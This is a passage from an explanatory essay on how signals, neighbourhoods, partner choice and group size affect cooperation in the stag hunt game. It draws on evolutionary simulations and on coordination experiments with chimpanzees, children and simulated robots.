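Zollman notes that the 15-point game is the most favorable to cooperation among games in which a hare hunter gains when the partner hunts stag. Strictly, a larger reward for a shared stag would favor cooperation even more, but stag would then be risk-dominant and have the larger basin even without signals. He adds that Skyrms "achieved similar results" with several other payoffs, but gives no figures for them.

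The rough method above gives some idea of what to expect. Two of the four strategies that send A hunt stag on hearing A. In a random draw, these two make up more than 3/4 of the A-senders 16% of the time, and more than 7/8 4% of the time. The population reaches all-stag if such a majority forms among the A-senders, the B-senders or both. For a baseline without signals, we can draw the same eight strategies but make everyone send A.

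| Game | Stag threshold | All-stag without signals | All-stag with two signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-point game | 1/2 | 50% | 75% (Skyrms also found 75%) |
| Basic game | 3/4 | 7% | about 29% |
| Aumann's game | 7/8 | 0.6% | about 8% |

The last two estimates are less reliable than the first. The method ignores that a response to one signal can spread merely because the players who have it also respond well to the other signal. If these estimates are even roughly right, signals make all-stag about four times as likely in the basic game and over ten times as likely in Aumann's, but most populations still end up hunting hare. "Similar results" would then describe only the direction of the effect, not its size.

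### Twenty people who copy one another

Under the replicator dynamics, a population that reaches a stable state stays there. In *Co-evolution of pre-play signaling and cooperation*, Santos, Pacheco and Skyrms (2011) instead model a finite population in which players imitate one another and new strategies occasionally appear. Such a population never stops changing, so they measure the proportion of time it spends in each state, which they can calculate without simulation. They find that having more signals available benefits cooperators, who can use the variety to predict what others will do and avoid being cheated.

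A small model of this kind shows how large the effect can be. In it, 20 people all use the same strategy until one of them switches to another at random. From then on, people compare their average payoff with that of a randomly chosen person and copy that person's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^−D), where D is how many more points that person earns. The next random switch happens only after the new strategy has either spread to everyone or disappeared.

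Even a useless strategy sometimes spreads by luck under this rule. A strategy that earns exactly the same as the old one has a 1 in 20 chance of taking over. If everyone in the basic game hunts hare and ignores the signals, a single handshaker has a 15% chance. Without signals, a lone stag hunter has a chance of about two in a hundred billion. Over the long run, the group spends the following proportions of its time cooperating:

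| Game | No signals | Two signals | Three signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | under 0.001% | 79% | 89% |
| Aumann's game | under 0.001% | 50% | 69% |
| Prisoner's dilemma (3, 1, 4, 2) | under 0.001% | 15% | 29% |

Mutual cooperation yields one point more than mutual non-cooperation in both the basic game and the prisoner's dilemma, so a handshaker is as likely to take over a population of hare hunters as one of defectors. But cooperation lasts longer in the basic game. If everyone cooperates and sends the same signal, a single player who stops cooperating has only a 3% chance of taking over in the basic game, compared with 67% in the prisoner's dilemma.

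A third signal helps partly because it gives mutants more ways to recognise one another. If everyone hunts hare whatever signal they receive, one in seven of the possible new strategies is a working handshake when there are two signals, compared with four in 23 when there are three. The percentages in the table depend on the size of the group and how reliably people copy success, so they illustrate the mechanism and are not predictions about any real group.

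These results also favor stag hunting much more than the basins did. In the basic game, about 29% of random starting points led to all-stag, but the group of 20 spends 79% of its time there. When everyone in the group uses one strategy, at least one signal is always unused, so a handshake can always work. At a random starting point, however, hare hunters send both signals, which blocks handshakes.

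*Homophily, heterophily and the diversity of messages among decision-making individuals* describes a simulated prisoner's dilemma in which signals also had a limited effect. Players met at random, and each carried one of four tags, which work like signals. Those who cooperated only with players who shared their tag made up 23% of the population, and defectors made up 61%.

### Programs that talk before they hunt

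In the models so far, the modeller listed every strategy in advance. Miller and Moser (2003), in *Communication and Coordination*, let strategies evolve to become more complicated. Each of their 30 players is a small computer program that can exchange meaningless tokens with its partner for several rounds before choosing stag or hare. The program has a few states. In each one, it either sends a particular token or makes its choice, and what it receives determines its next state. Every program plays every other, the more successful ones leave more copies, and each copy has a 50% chance of a random change.

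Their payoffs a, b, c, d were 20, 10, 18.5 and 12 in the main runs, which puts the stag threshold at 57%. Miller and Moser counted a generation as stag-hunting if more than 60% of its games ended with both players hunting stag. Over a million generations, the proportion that met this standard was:

| States per program | 1 token | 2 tokens | 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 87% | 96% |
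| 4 | 90% | 97% | 99% |

Without any tokens, it was also 0%. Programs with two states did no better, because a program needs at least three to use a signal: one to send it, one to hunt stag and one to hunt hare. A single token is enough for communication, since a program can also send nothing and choose its act immediately, which its partner will detect.

These populations kept switching between stag and hare. With three states and two tokens, a period of stag hunting lasted about 5,300 generations on average and a period of hare hunting about 720. The switches from hare to stag depended on programs that sent a token first and then chose their act based on the reply. Such programs made up about 5% of the population in an ordinary hare-hunting period, 25% just before a switch to stag, and 61% by the end of the switch. Their share then fell to 8%. When Miller and Moser removed these programs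 as soon as they appeared, the population never switched from hare to stag again.

This is about as direct a test of transient information as a simulation can provide, and it adds a reason why the information disappears. The talking programs were easily damaged: a single random change turned 36% of them into another type of program, compared with 12% of those that hunted stag without talking. Once everyone hunted stag, programs did equally well with or without the ability to use signals, so selection neither eliminated the talking programs nor repaired the damage.

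Signals did not keep their advantage under all payoffs. When Miller and Moser raised c to 19, which raises the threshold to 67%, populations hunted stag between almost none and about 70% of the time, depending on the number of states and tokens. Much above 19, they nearly always hunted hare. The group of 20 described above did far better at a threshold of 75%, probably because new strategies arrived there one at a time. In Miller and Moser's model, half the programs change in every generation, which constantly damages new handshakes and keeps producing hare hunters by accident.

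### A hundred signals with a price

The largest of these models, from *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour, 2026), has 1,800 players and 100 signals, each with a fixed cost between 0 and 0.5 points. Players inherit a tendency to send some signals more than others, and a list of signals whose senders they will cooperate with. They meet one random partner per generation. Cooperation quickly became almost universal in the stag hunt, where players settled on a few low-cost signals, but remained partial in the prisoner's dilemma.

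It is tempting to read this as strong evidence that signals solve the stag hunt, but the payoffs were 5, 0, 3 and 1. The stag threshold is therefore

(1 − 0) / ((5 − 3) + (1 − 0)) = 1/3.

Stag is already risk-dominant. If players begin by cooperating with about half the signals they hear, the population starts well above the threshold and should end up hunting stag even without signals.

The rule for reproduction makes stag hunting easier still. A player's chance of being a parent is proportional to e raised to the power of that player's payoff. Ignoring the cost of signals, a player who shares a stag gets a weight of e⁵, or about 148, while two hare hunters get about 2.7 each and a lone stag hunter gets 1. Stag hunters therefore leave more offspring on average whenever more than about 1.3% of partners hunt stag, which is 24 players in a population of 1,800.

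The article's main text contains no run of the stag hunt without signals, which would be the obvious comparison. But one of its simplified mathematical models comes close to providing it. In this model, Abolhasani and colleagues ignore any link between the signals players send and the signals they cooperate with. If x is the average probability that a partner cooperates, cooperating then pays

2x − (1 − x) = 3x − 1

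more than not cooperating, whichever signal the player has heard. That is the ordinary stag hunt with a threshold of 1/3. The simplified model still produces near-complete cooperation, so the result does not depend on players using signals to tell partners apart.

For the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation survives in the full simulation but collapses under the same simplification, so the link between signals and responses must help sustain it. *Evolution of costly signaling and partial cooperation* (Salahshour, 2019) offers an explanation from an earlier version of the model. When few players send a signal, those willing to cooperate with its senders lose very little, so this willingness can return. More players then adopt the signal, defectors exploit it, and the process repeats with another signal. The 2026 article therefore gives better evidence about signals in the prisoner's dilemma than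 in the stag hunt. Running the same model with the payoffs of the basic game, with and without signals, would be more informative.

A signal's cost could also affect where a population ends up. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020), which studies a prisoner's dilemma where players can observe some of their partner's past behaviour, points out that free signals may change little because the population may already be using all of them. A slightly costly signal stays unused until someone benefits from sending it, so it remains available as a secret handshake. But the cost also makes the handshake harder to start. Two handshakers among 20 people in Aumann's game get ahead only if the signal costs less than about 0.1 points. A signal would help stag hunting more than a free one if its cost were below that limit but high enough to keep hare hunters from sending it idly.

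### What does a possible path explain?

No real population began as a random mixture of eight strategies, so Skyrms's 75% is not the probability that some group of early humans learned to cooperate. The Philosophers' Magazine sets out the usual defence of such models, using Skyrms's work on signalling as its example. We can seldom find out how an ability actually evolved, but we can look for conditions that would have been sufficient for it to evolve. The story is more convincing if it needs only limited and generic resources.

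The signalling models do well by this standard in assuming little about the players, who need no language, foresight or trust, but they assume more about the payoffs. Skyrms's best-known figures come from a game with a threshold of 1/2, and Miller and Moser's main runs used a threshold of 57%. Signals that often lead to cooperation at these thresholds may rarely do so at 7/8.

Zollman also worries that an explanation may hold only for one particular rule for how a population changes. The evidence on this point is better, because signals make stag hunting more common in three models with different rules. Players reproduce in proportion to their payoffs in the first, copy one another in the second, and are randomly altered programs in the third. The agreement on direction is more informative than any of the individual percentages, which vary a great deal with the details.

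The account is hard to test against history because the information in the signals is transient. We should expect to find a cooperative population with meaningless greetings whether the greetings helped bring about cooperation and then lost their meaning, or never had any effect. To distinguish these explanations, one would have to observe a population while it was changing, or remove its signals, as Miller and Moser did with their programs.

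Another objection is that signals without beliefs may be enough for simple coordination but not for a stag hunt. Two early humans without language could use a glance or gesture to make sure they were watching the same animal, since neither would gain by misleading the other. But a gesture may be an unreliable sign that the other will join a risky hunt, and the hunters may need beliefs about each other's beliefs to keep cooperating.

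The objection is right that signals can become unreliable, as a handshake does when too many cheats copy it, but a signal only has to be reliable until stag hunting has spread. After that, a hunter does best to hunt stag because nearly everyone else does, whatever the partner signals or either of them believes.

Mutual beliefs could still help in a group where some people hunt stag and others don't, or after an accident has disturbed an established practice. Two hunters who each know that the other expects a stag hunt can keep cooperating even when the general level of cooperation has fallen below the threshold. But beliefs about motives can also hinder cooperation, as they do for Aumann's listener.

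## What changes when players meet only neighbours, or hunt in large groups?

In a large population that mixes at random, a few stag hunters almost never meet one another. If they live side by side and hunt only with their neighbours, they meet often. This could favour stag hunting even without signals, but whether it does depends on how people decide what to hunt next.

### Neighbours who choose the best reply

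Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, studied players who meet only a few neighbours. In the simplest version, they stand in a circle and each plays with the person on either side. Apart from occasional mistakes, everyone chooses the best reply to what their two neighbours did last time. In the basic game, a player with one neighbour hunting stag and one hunting hare would average 2 from stag and 3 from hare, so a single hare-hunting neighbour is enough to make someone give up stag.

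Suppose 20 people in a circle all hunt stag, and two who stand next to each other switch to hare by mistake. Each now has a hare-hunting neighbour, so both stay with hare, and the next person on either side switches to hare for the same reason. Two more people switch each round, and after nine rounds nobody hunts stag. The opposite change takes at least ten simultaneous mistakes, because any two adjacent hare hunters who remain will start the spread again. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) sets out the method used for this count.

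When all 20 people meet one another and each makes a mistake one time in a hundred, they can expect to hunt stag for about 730,000 rounds. On the circle, some pair of neighbours makes a mistake in the same round about once in 500 rounds. A larger circle doesn't lengthen this wait, since it contains more pairs. Ellison concludes that the behaviour of a large, randomly mixing population depends largely on its history, while among neighbours the long-run prediction can come true soon enough to matter. In *Stag Hunt with Neighbors*, Skyrms (2003) calls the result for neighbours the bad news, because hare hunting is contagious.

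A grid is no better for stag hunting when players choose best replies. Zollman describes a model by In Ho Lee and Ákos Valentinyi in which each player has four neighbours and nobody makes mistakes. As the grid grows, the probability that hare hunting takes over approaches one.

But best replies don't favour hare on every network. Skyrms imagines a group in which everyone hunts only with a central figure, the Huntsman, who reconsiders his choice much less often than the others. If everyone hunts hare and he happens to switch to stag, stag becomes the others' best reply in the next round, and they are all hunting it by the time he reconsiders. A switch to hare spreads in the same way, so the group spends about half its time in each state.

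### Neighbours who copy success

Skyrms got a very different result when players on a grid imitated their neighbours. The grid had 100 rows of 100 players, with opposite edges joined so that everyone had eight neighbours. After each round, players adopted the strategy of their most successful neighbour if that neighbour had done better than they had. Stag hunting took over in 99% of the starting populations he tried.

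To see why the rule matters, suppose three adjacent players on a circle hunt stag and everyone else hunts hare. In the basic game, the middle stag hunter averages 4, the two at the ends average 2, and the hare hunters get 3.

| | Average payoff | Choosing the best reply | Copying the best neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Middle stag hunter** | 4 | Stays with stag | Stays with stag |
| **End stag hunter** | 2 | Turns to hare | Stays with stag |
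| **Hare hunter next to the block** | 3 | Stays with hare | Stays with hare |

A stag hunter at the end of the block would do better by hunting hare, but if he imitates whoever he sees doing best, he keeps hunting stag, because the person in the middle does best of all. The only stag hunter that the hare hunter next to the block can see is the one at the end, who does poorly, so the block stays the same size. If people can also see their neighbours' neighbours, that hare hunter sees the person in the middle and copies him, and the block grows by two people a round.

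On the grid, stag hunting can spread without this wider view. A rectangular patch of hare hunters in the middle of a large area of stag hunters disappears from its corners inwards, provided a hare is worth less than 7/8 of a shared stag. The stag hunter diagonally outside a corner has seven stag-hunting neighbours and one who hunts hare, so he averages 3.5. The hare hunter in the corner gets 3, sees that this neighbour does better, and switches. The hare hunters next to him are then exposed in the same way. A square patch of stag hunters among hare hunters doesn't shrink, because those at its edges can see someone inside who is doing better than any hare hunter.

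Skyrms later argued that stag hunting spreads most reliably when people can copy others well beyond those they play with. His biological example is a plant that competes with the plants next to it but scatters its seeds widely. Weidenholzer's survey supports him with results for players arranged in a circle who imitate others and occasionally make mistakes. If each person plays with two neighbours and sees only those two, the players end up hunting hare in the long run. If they can see further, three adjacent stag hunters are enough to convert everyone, and in any circle of more than nine people, everyone hunts stag in the long run.

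Laboratory results give less support to imitation. Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus (1998), in *Coordination and local interaction*, had people play a three-player coordination game repeatedly. Fixed groups quickly settled on the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but people who played with their neighbours around a circle ended up at the risk-dominant one. *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures* reports a similar difference and finds that enlarging the neighbourhoods on the circle had no long-run effect.

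In *Coordination on Networks*, Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013) found that people did not hunt stag more often on a cliquish network, where a person's contacts tend to know one another, than on a random one, although simulations had led the researchers to expect it. The participants were not simply choosing best replies either, and the simulations matched their behaviour only when the researchers built in the rule that people had actually followed. Skyrms's 99% is therefore a result about imitators, and it shouldn't be expected of a group just because its members meet only their neighbours.

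### What signals add

Zollman gave Skyrms's imitators two signals and started them with a random mixture of the eight strategies. Over 10,000 runs, an average of more than 99.9% of players were hunting stag at the end, and no run ended with less than 98.9%. About 13% of the runs had not settled after 10,000 generations, but nearly everyone in them was hunting stag too.

These figures come from a game in which a shared stag is worth 2 and a hare 1, which puts the stag threshold at 1/2. Zollman also tried payoffs less favourable to stag hunting. The average stayed above 96% until a hare was worth 7/8 of a shared stag, the same ratio at which patches of hare hunters stop losing their corners. With payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 2, where a hare hunter earns more if the partner hunts stag, the average was 99.5%, but populations took about three times as long to settle.

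These results don't prove that the signals helped, because Skyrms's players had nearly always ended up all hunting stag without them. Zollman considers the possibility that the signals were merely "staying out of the way". To find out what they contributed, he asks how many mutations it takes to break up a population in which everyone hunts hare.

Without signals, a lone stag hunter gets nothing and goes back to hare in the next round. Stag hunting can spread only if somebody earns more from it than a hare hunter does, which requires at least five of that person's eight neighbours to hunt stag too. So at least six people close together must switch in the same round. In the basic game, eight must switch, and even then stag hunting would spread only to a block of nine and stop.

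With signals, two mutations are enough if the hare hunters leave a signal unused. As in the randomly mixing group of 20, the two handshakers need not appear at the same time, but here they must be neighbours. In the basic game, each then averages

(7 × 3 + 4) / 8 = 3.125.

Handshakers never hunt stag alone against the native hare hunters, so even those at the edge of their group do better than the natives they face. All their neighbours therefore copy them. The group grows by one row in every direction each round and covers the whole grid in about 50 rounds.

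The handshake also works on the grid in some cases where it would fail in a randomly mixing population. When hare hunters already use both signals, a handshaker on the grid only needs a signal that none of their eight neighbours use. If 10,000 hare hunters send A or B at random, about 78 of them have eight neighbours who all send the same signal. Any of these 78 can use the other signal and wait for a neighbour to join in, after which the other seven neighbours copy them.

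The resulting block of nine may then border on hare hunters who send B as well. In the worst case, a handshaker in the middle of one side hunts stag with five partners and alone against three, for an average of 5a/8. The hare hunter opposite averages (3c + 5d)/8. The block therefore grows only if

a > d + 3c/5.

In the 15-point game the right-hand side is 11.8, so the block spreads. Two neighbours can therefore start a change that would require a third of the population if everyone met at random and half the hare hunters sent B. In Aumann's game the right-hand side is also 11.8, but a shared stag is worth only 9. In the basic game the right-hand side is 4.8 and a shared stag is worth 4. In both games the block survives but does not grow. Zollman finds that the block can grow in any stag hunt if players can copy the most successful of their 24 nearest neighbours.

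The other-signal state, which is stable when people meet at random, also disappears when they meet only neighbours. On Zollman's grid, most players in this state switch signals every round, because they keep copying a neighbour who happened to be surrounded by people sending the other signal. A mutant who hunts stag with everyone can take over if its neighbours are sending the right signal when it appears. With about one mutation per generation, every population that started with only other-signal hunters reached a state where everyone hunts stag, after 107 generations on average.

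The signals keep some of their meaning on the grid even when everyone hunts stag. Most final populations contain six of the eight strategies, and small groups of same-signal hunters live among players who send the same signal as they do. Someone who knows which part of the grid a signal came from can tell what kind of strategy its sender uses. Zollman calls this regional meaning. Part of it disappears if players sometimes switch to a strategy that does equally well.

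J. McKenzie Alexander's *Cheap Talk, Reinforcement Learning, and the Emergence of Cooperation* (2015) models a network of players who learn from their own results instead of copying successful neighbours. Costless signals also lead these players to cooperate, provided they give recent results more weight than old ones. Otherwise, a long record of safe but modest rewards would presumably outweigh a few early successes with something new.

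### Learning whom to hunt with

Stag hunters can also find one another without signals if they can choose their partners. In *A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation*, Skyrms and Pemantle (2000) have each member of a small group visit one other member a day. Each member's chance of visiting another is proportional to a weight that starts at 1. After a meeting, each adds their payoff to their weight for the other. A shared stag is worth 1, a hare is worth 0.75 whatever the other person hunts, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. The stag threshold is therefore 3/4, as in the basic game.

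In a group of five stag hunters and five hare hunters who never change what they hunt, a stag hunter's first visit is to another stag hunter with probability 4/9. Her visits to hare hunters add nothing to their combined weight, which stays at 5. Once she has earned 20 points with the other stag hunters, their combined weight is 24, and she visits one of them 83% of the time.

Hare hunters earn the same from everyone, so it is less obvious why they too end up with their own kind. Skyrms and Pemantle (2004) explain in *Learning to Network* that both hosts and visitors learn. Once stag hunters stop visiting hare hunters, only other hare hunters visit them, and those visits add to their weights for one another. In the long run, hunters of each type visit only their own type. The stag hunters then earn 1 per meeting instead of the 0.5 they would average in a large, evenly split population that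 met at random.

When people can also change what they hunt, the outcome depends on timing. Skyrms and Pemantle added a fixed chance each day that a person would look around the group and switch to whichever strategy was doing better.

| Daily chance of reconsidering | All-stag | All-hare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 22% | 78% |
| 1 in 100 | 71% | 29% |

If people often reconsider what to hunt, they do so while they still meet partners almost at random and hare hunters are ahead. If they rarely reconsider, stag hunters have time to find one another and become more successful. Skyrms and Pemantle found the same pattern when people learned both whom to visit and what to hunt from their own rewards. But Skyrms reports that if people choose the best reply to their last partner instead of copying the successful, the group splits permanently into stag hunters and hare hunters who never meet each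 other.

The cost of keeping a partner can matter as well. Weidenholzer describes a model by Sanjeev Goyal and Fernando Vega-Redondo in which players choose both their acts and their partners, and pay a fee k for each partnership. In the basic game, with a fee between 0 and 3, a hare hunter nets 3 − k from every partner and will keep them all. A stag hunter nets 4 − k from other stag hunters and drops everybody else. Stag hunting therefore pays better when the share of stag hunters is above

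(3 − k) / (4 − k).

This is 3/4 when partnerships are free, 1/2 when the fee k is 2 and 1/3 when it is 2.5. When players make rare mistakes, a large population spends nearly all its time hunting hare if the fee is below 2 and hunting stag if it is above 2. A high fee helps because a partnership that yields only a hare is barely worth the fee, while one that yields a shared stag still is.

Skyrms points out that handshakes, neighbourhoods and partner choice all work by making cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance. Once everyone hunts stag, none of them is needed. At the start, however, neighbourhoods or partner choice must make stag hunters meet each other most of the time, while a handshake needs only a slight tendency for them to meet. Suppose a few stag hunters in the basic game meet one another with probability r. Without signals they average 4r, so they do better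 than hare hunters, who get 3, only if r is above 3/4. Handshakers with a signal nobody else uses average 3 + r, which is more than 3 whenever r is above zero.

Hare hunters can't defeat partner choice by copying a signal. But partner choice requires people to meet repeatedly, tell one another apart and be free to avoid those who let them down, whereas a handshake can work between strangers who meet once.

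### When everyone must stay at his post

Rousseau's hunting party had more than two members. Suppose ten people play a version of the basic game in which each stag hunter gets 4 if all ten hunt stag and nothing otherwise, while a hare is always worth 3. If each of the others independently hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag is worthwhile only if p⁹ is at least 3/4, so p must be at least about 97%. If p were 90%, the other nine would all hunt stag only 39% of the time.

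| Hunters, all of them needed | How likely each of the others must be to hunt stag |
|---|---|
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 87% |
| 10 | 97% |
| 100 | 99.7% |
| 1,000 | 99.97% |

The last row is the size of the group that Hume thought could never agree to drain a meadow.

A secret handshake is still safe in such a group but brings almost no reward at first. If handshakers make up a share e of a large population, and groups of ten form at random, a handshaker has nine fellow handshakers with probability e⁹ and averages 3 + e⁹ points. That is one billionth of a point more than the hare hunters get when handshakers are a tenth of the population, and only 0.002 more when they are half of it. Cheats are also more dangerous, since one is enough to ruin a hunt for nine others. Handshakers must outnumber them by about 31 to one, compared with three to one in pairs.

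Large hunts therefore depend much more on cooperators being able to find one another. In *Network formation by reinforcement learning*, Pemantle and Skyrms let players choose two partners at a time for a three-person hunt that pays 4 if all three hunt stag. If six stag hunters and six hare hunters met at random, a stag hunter would average about 0.7, far below the 3 that hunting hare pays. But stag hunters soon learned from experience to avoid hare hunters. When past results lost half their weight each round, the chance of a stag hunter visiting a hare hunter fell below half a percent within 50 rounds in all 1,000 runs.

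### Signalling for a quorum

Many joint projects need only a certain number of participants, called a quorum. If five hunters out of nine are enough in the basic game, and those who stay out still get 3, a hunter does better by joining when each of the others is more than about 56% likely to hunt stag. If all nine are needed, the threshold is 96%.

Pacheco, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2015), in *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action with Signaling for a Quorum*, asked whether signals could evolve in groups of this kind. In their main example, a population of 100 forms groups of nine, and each group needs five cooperators. The project is worth doing only in some conditions. Bacteria, for instance, may need to act together when they are starving but not when food is plentiful. Each individual observes the conditions, sends one of two signals, and responds to whichever signal the majority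 sent. A strategy specifies which signal to send in each condition and how to respond to each majority signal, so there are 16 possible strategies.

One of the two signals has a cost, and the other is free and can be silence. In the main example, contributing to the project costs 0.5. If conditions call for cooperation and all nine players contribute, each ends up with 4.5. If only five contribute, they get about 2.3 each, while the four who don't contribute still share the benefit and get 2.8 each. If only four contribute, those four lose the 0.5 they each put in.

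Two ways of signalling emerged. In the more common one, individuals send the costly signal when cooperation is needed, and contribute if most of the group sends it. In the other, silence means that cooperation is needed, and the costly signal means that it isn't. The second way costs less when cooperation is needed most of the time, but other strategies can usually invade it. The first dominates only if the signal costs less than about half as much as contributing.

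Pacheco and colleagues found that signalling was most common where projects required more cooperators, and that cooperation rose with signalling. This is encouraging because uncoordinated individuals are most likely to fail at those projects. However, it is only indirect evidence about costless promises. The signals describe the surroundings rather than the sender's intentions, so they help partly by preventing wasted effort when no project is worth doing. A population that didn't need to tell good conditions from bad would not gain that benefit.

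Larger groups needed stricter requirements before signalling became common, probably because each contributor gets less back in a larger group. In a group of nine, contributing 0.5 returns about 0.56 to the contributor once there is a quorum, so joining is still worthwhile. In a group of 18 it returns only 0.28. An individual who expects the others to supply the quorum then does better by shirking, and the project is no longer a stag hunt. If all 18 are needed, nobody can leave the work to the rest, and each again does better by contributing as long as the others do. A strict requirement thus removes the excuse that Hume expected each of his thousand neighbours to look for, but it also means that one person's failure to contribute is enough to ruin the project.

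## Do apes, children and language models coordinate by signalling?

The adults in the laboratory experiments already had a word for each act. Chimpanzees hunt monkeys in groups without such words, so studying them can show whether stag hunters need to signal at all before acting.

### Chimpanzees that go first

Bullinger, Wyman and colleagues (2011), in *Coordination of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) in a Stag Hunt Game*, gave pairs of chimpanzees a choice between food that each could get alone and better food that they could get only together. Each chimpanzee was already eating the poorer food when the better food appeared. A chimpanzee that left lost the poorer food for good and got nothing unless its partner came too. Both went for the better food in 91% of trials, whether or not a barrier stood between them.

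The chimpanzees hardly communicated before deciding. One went first and the other followed. The leader tried to get a slow partner's attention in only about 8% of trials.

Going first is not a costless signal, because the leader has already given up its safe food. In Aumann's game a promise to hunt the stag would be suspect, but going first can still work, because a follower who sees that the leader is committed to the stag does best to join. The follower doesn't have to take the leader's word, but does have to notice that the leader has gone. A leader who expects the follower to join can safely go first.

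Duguid, Wyman and colleagues (2014), in *Coordination strategies of chimpanzees and human children in a Stag Hunt game*, made coordination harder and raised the value of the safe food. Each chimpanzee had a bottle of weak fruit syrup behind a door that locked once the animal let go of it. A platform at the other end of the cages held a piece of banana for each, and the two could raise the platform only by pulling on a rope together. In half the trials, a barrier hid the partners from each other until both had reached the platform. A recording of a closing door played throughout, so neither could hear the other leave.

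The table compares the results with those of the earlier game, and with those of four-year-old children in similar games.

| | Chimpanzees, easier game | Chimpanzees, harder game | Children, easier game | Children, harder game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals who left the safe reward | 94% | 69% | 98% | 88% |
| Pairs who both went for the joint reward | 91% | 53% | 96% | 85% |
| Trials with communication before either left | 0% | 0% | 4% | 48% |

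In the harder game, both chimpanzees left the syrup for the banana in 53% of trials, and only one did in 32%. If each had left 69% of the time regardless of the other, both would have gone in 48% of trials, so they did little better than chance. They looked around more before leaving, but just as often when the barrier hid their partner, so they may only have been checking that the banana was there.

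Duguid and colleagues changed the value of the safe food and the view of the partner at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. One result suggests that the effect came from the view, because chimpanzees that started with the trials without a barrier mismatched no more often in those trials than in the easier game. But the experiment had only ten chimpanzees, and eight of them had taken part in the earlier one.

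Wild chimpanzees may signal more than this. Melis and Rossano (2022), in *When and how do non-human great apes communicate to support cooperation?*, describe reports that calls at the start of a hunt seem to rouse others to join. Some researchers attribute these calls to general excitement, a view that *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* disputes. In the evolutionary models, the caller need not intend to inform anyone, so an excited cry could work as a signal if chimpanzees gave it mostly when they were about to hunt.

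Captive chimpanzees respond to some signals. In *Orang-utans and chimpanzees cooperate strategically based on the partner's incentives*, Völter, Felsche and colleagues (2026) gave one ape a tool that it could use to get food for itself or pass to a partner. The partner could then use the tool to release food for both, or only for itself. Chimpanzees passed the tool more often when the partner begged or tried to get their attention, but orang-utans did not. With six chimpanzees and five orang-utans, the difference between the species was barely statistically significant.

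Begging has the same weakness as the promise in Aumann's game, since a partner wants the tool whether or not it means to share. Partners who received the tool chose to share only 19% of the time when the private option offered food as good as the shared one, but 94% of the time when the private food was worse. Yet there was no clear evidence that the apes holding the tool took the partner's private food into account.

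### Children who point out the prize

In Duguid and colleagues' easier game, children could collect rice puffs alone but could reach gummy bears only by pulling on two ropes together. Like the chimpanzees, they mostly went first or followed without saying anything beforehand. In the harder game, the safe reward was chocolate cereal, a longer barrier hid the partner, and music covered any sounds. The children talked much more before leaving, and they reached the joint reward in 85% of trials, which was not a statistically significant drop from the easier game.

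Before leaving, the children mostly shared information, typically "the balls are there!" (the gummy bears came in red balls). Once they had left, they mostly gave orders, such as "Hurry up!" They rarely needed to promise anything. If both children want the gummy bears and each knows the other has noticed them, each has some reason to expect the other to go.

All the children were free to talk, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done in silence. Wyman, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2012), in *Non-verbal communication enables children's coordination in a "Stag Hunt" game*, provide better evidence that a signal can change what children do, because they randomly assigned children to receive one or not. Each four-year-old sat next to an adult at a set of sloping tubes with holes. The child could use a small wooden disc to plug the hole in his or her own tube and catch a plain sticker.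 Better prizes for both players sometimes came down a wider middle tube, but its hole was so large that plugging it took both players' discs. The child couldn't see where the adult put her disc.

When the better prizes appeared, the adult either looked only at them or also met the child's eye and smiled. In the first such round, 19 of 23 children tried for the joint prize after the smile, compared with 11 of 23 without it. The smile was as close to a costless signal as such an experiment is likely to get. It committed the adult to nothing, so she could still have plugged her own tube. Wyman and colleagues can't tell whether the children took it as an invitation or only as a sign that both had seen the prizes.

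*The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* reports that when working alone and working together bring equal rewards, chimpanzees choose each equally often, while children prefer to work together. If children value cooperation itself, their stag threshold is lower than the food or stickers alone would make it, so they may also need less persuading to cooperate.

### Robots that must learn how to hunt

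The chimpanzees and children learned how to get the joint reward before the experiment began. Most evolutionary models also assume that this skill comes ready-made, since a single mutation turns a hare hunter into a competent stag hunter. Bernard, André and Bredeche (2016) dropped this assumption in *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate*. They simulated pairs of wheeled robots in an arena with nine hares and nine stags, all stationary. A robot caught its prey by staying close to it for long enough. A hare was worth 50 points. A stag was worth 500 to each robot if both were there when it was caught, but nothing to a robot on its own. A small neural network steered each robot and changed by random mutation over 3,000 generations.

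With these payoffs, the stag threshold is only 50/500, or 10%. When a single gene determined what each individual hunted, the population switched from hare to stag in all 30 runs. When the robots had to evolve the behaviour itself, after first evolving among hares alone, stag hunting appeared in only 1 of 30 runs, and stags made up less than 30% of the prey in that run.

A robot had to evolve a preference for stags and also a way to reach the same stag as its partner. Neither was much use without the other. In the runs where cooperation succeeded, the robots circled each other as they moved, which kept the partner in view of their forward-facing cameras while both approached a stag. Bernard and colleagues also tried several changes to the conditions:

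| Change | Result in 30 runs that started with hare hunters |
|---|---|
| A stag caught alone is worth 50 | 2 switched completely to stag; in 3 more, over half the prey were stags |
| Each robot's partner is its clone | 4 became cooperative; in 2 more, over 75% of the prey were stags |
| 6 prey instead of 18 | In 9, over 30% of the prey were stags |
| 30 prey instead of 18 | None became cooperative |

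The first change lets robots start approaching stags without losing anything. Clones help because a robot with a useful mutation always has a partner that shares it. With fewer prey, two robots are more likely to end up at the same stag by accident. But most runs failed to become cooperative under any of these conditions.

The robots had no signals to send, so the experiment doesn't test the secret handshake. But it does reveal an assumption behind the handshake, that mutants who recognise each other already know how to catch a stag together. If they don't, they gain nothing from recognising each other. Bernard and colleagues suggest that communication or following that evolved for some other purpose might help them acquire this ability.

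### Language models with one word each

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from human writing. Experiments with them, like the laboratory experiments with adults, can therefore test only how players use a shared language, not how such a language originates.

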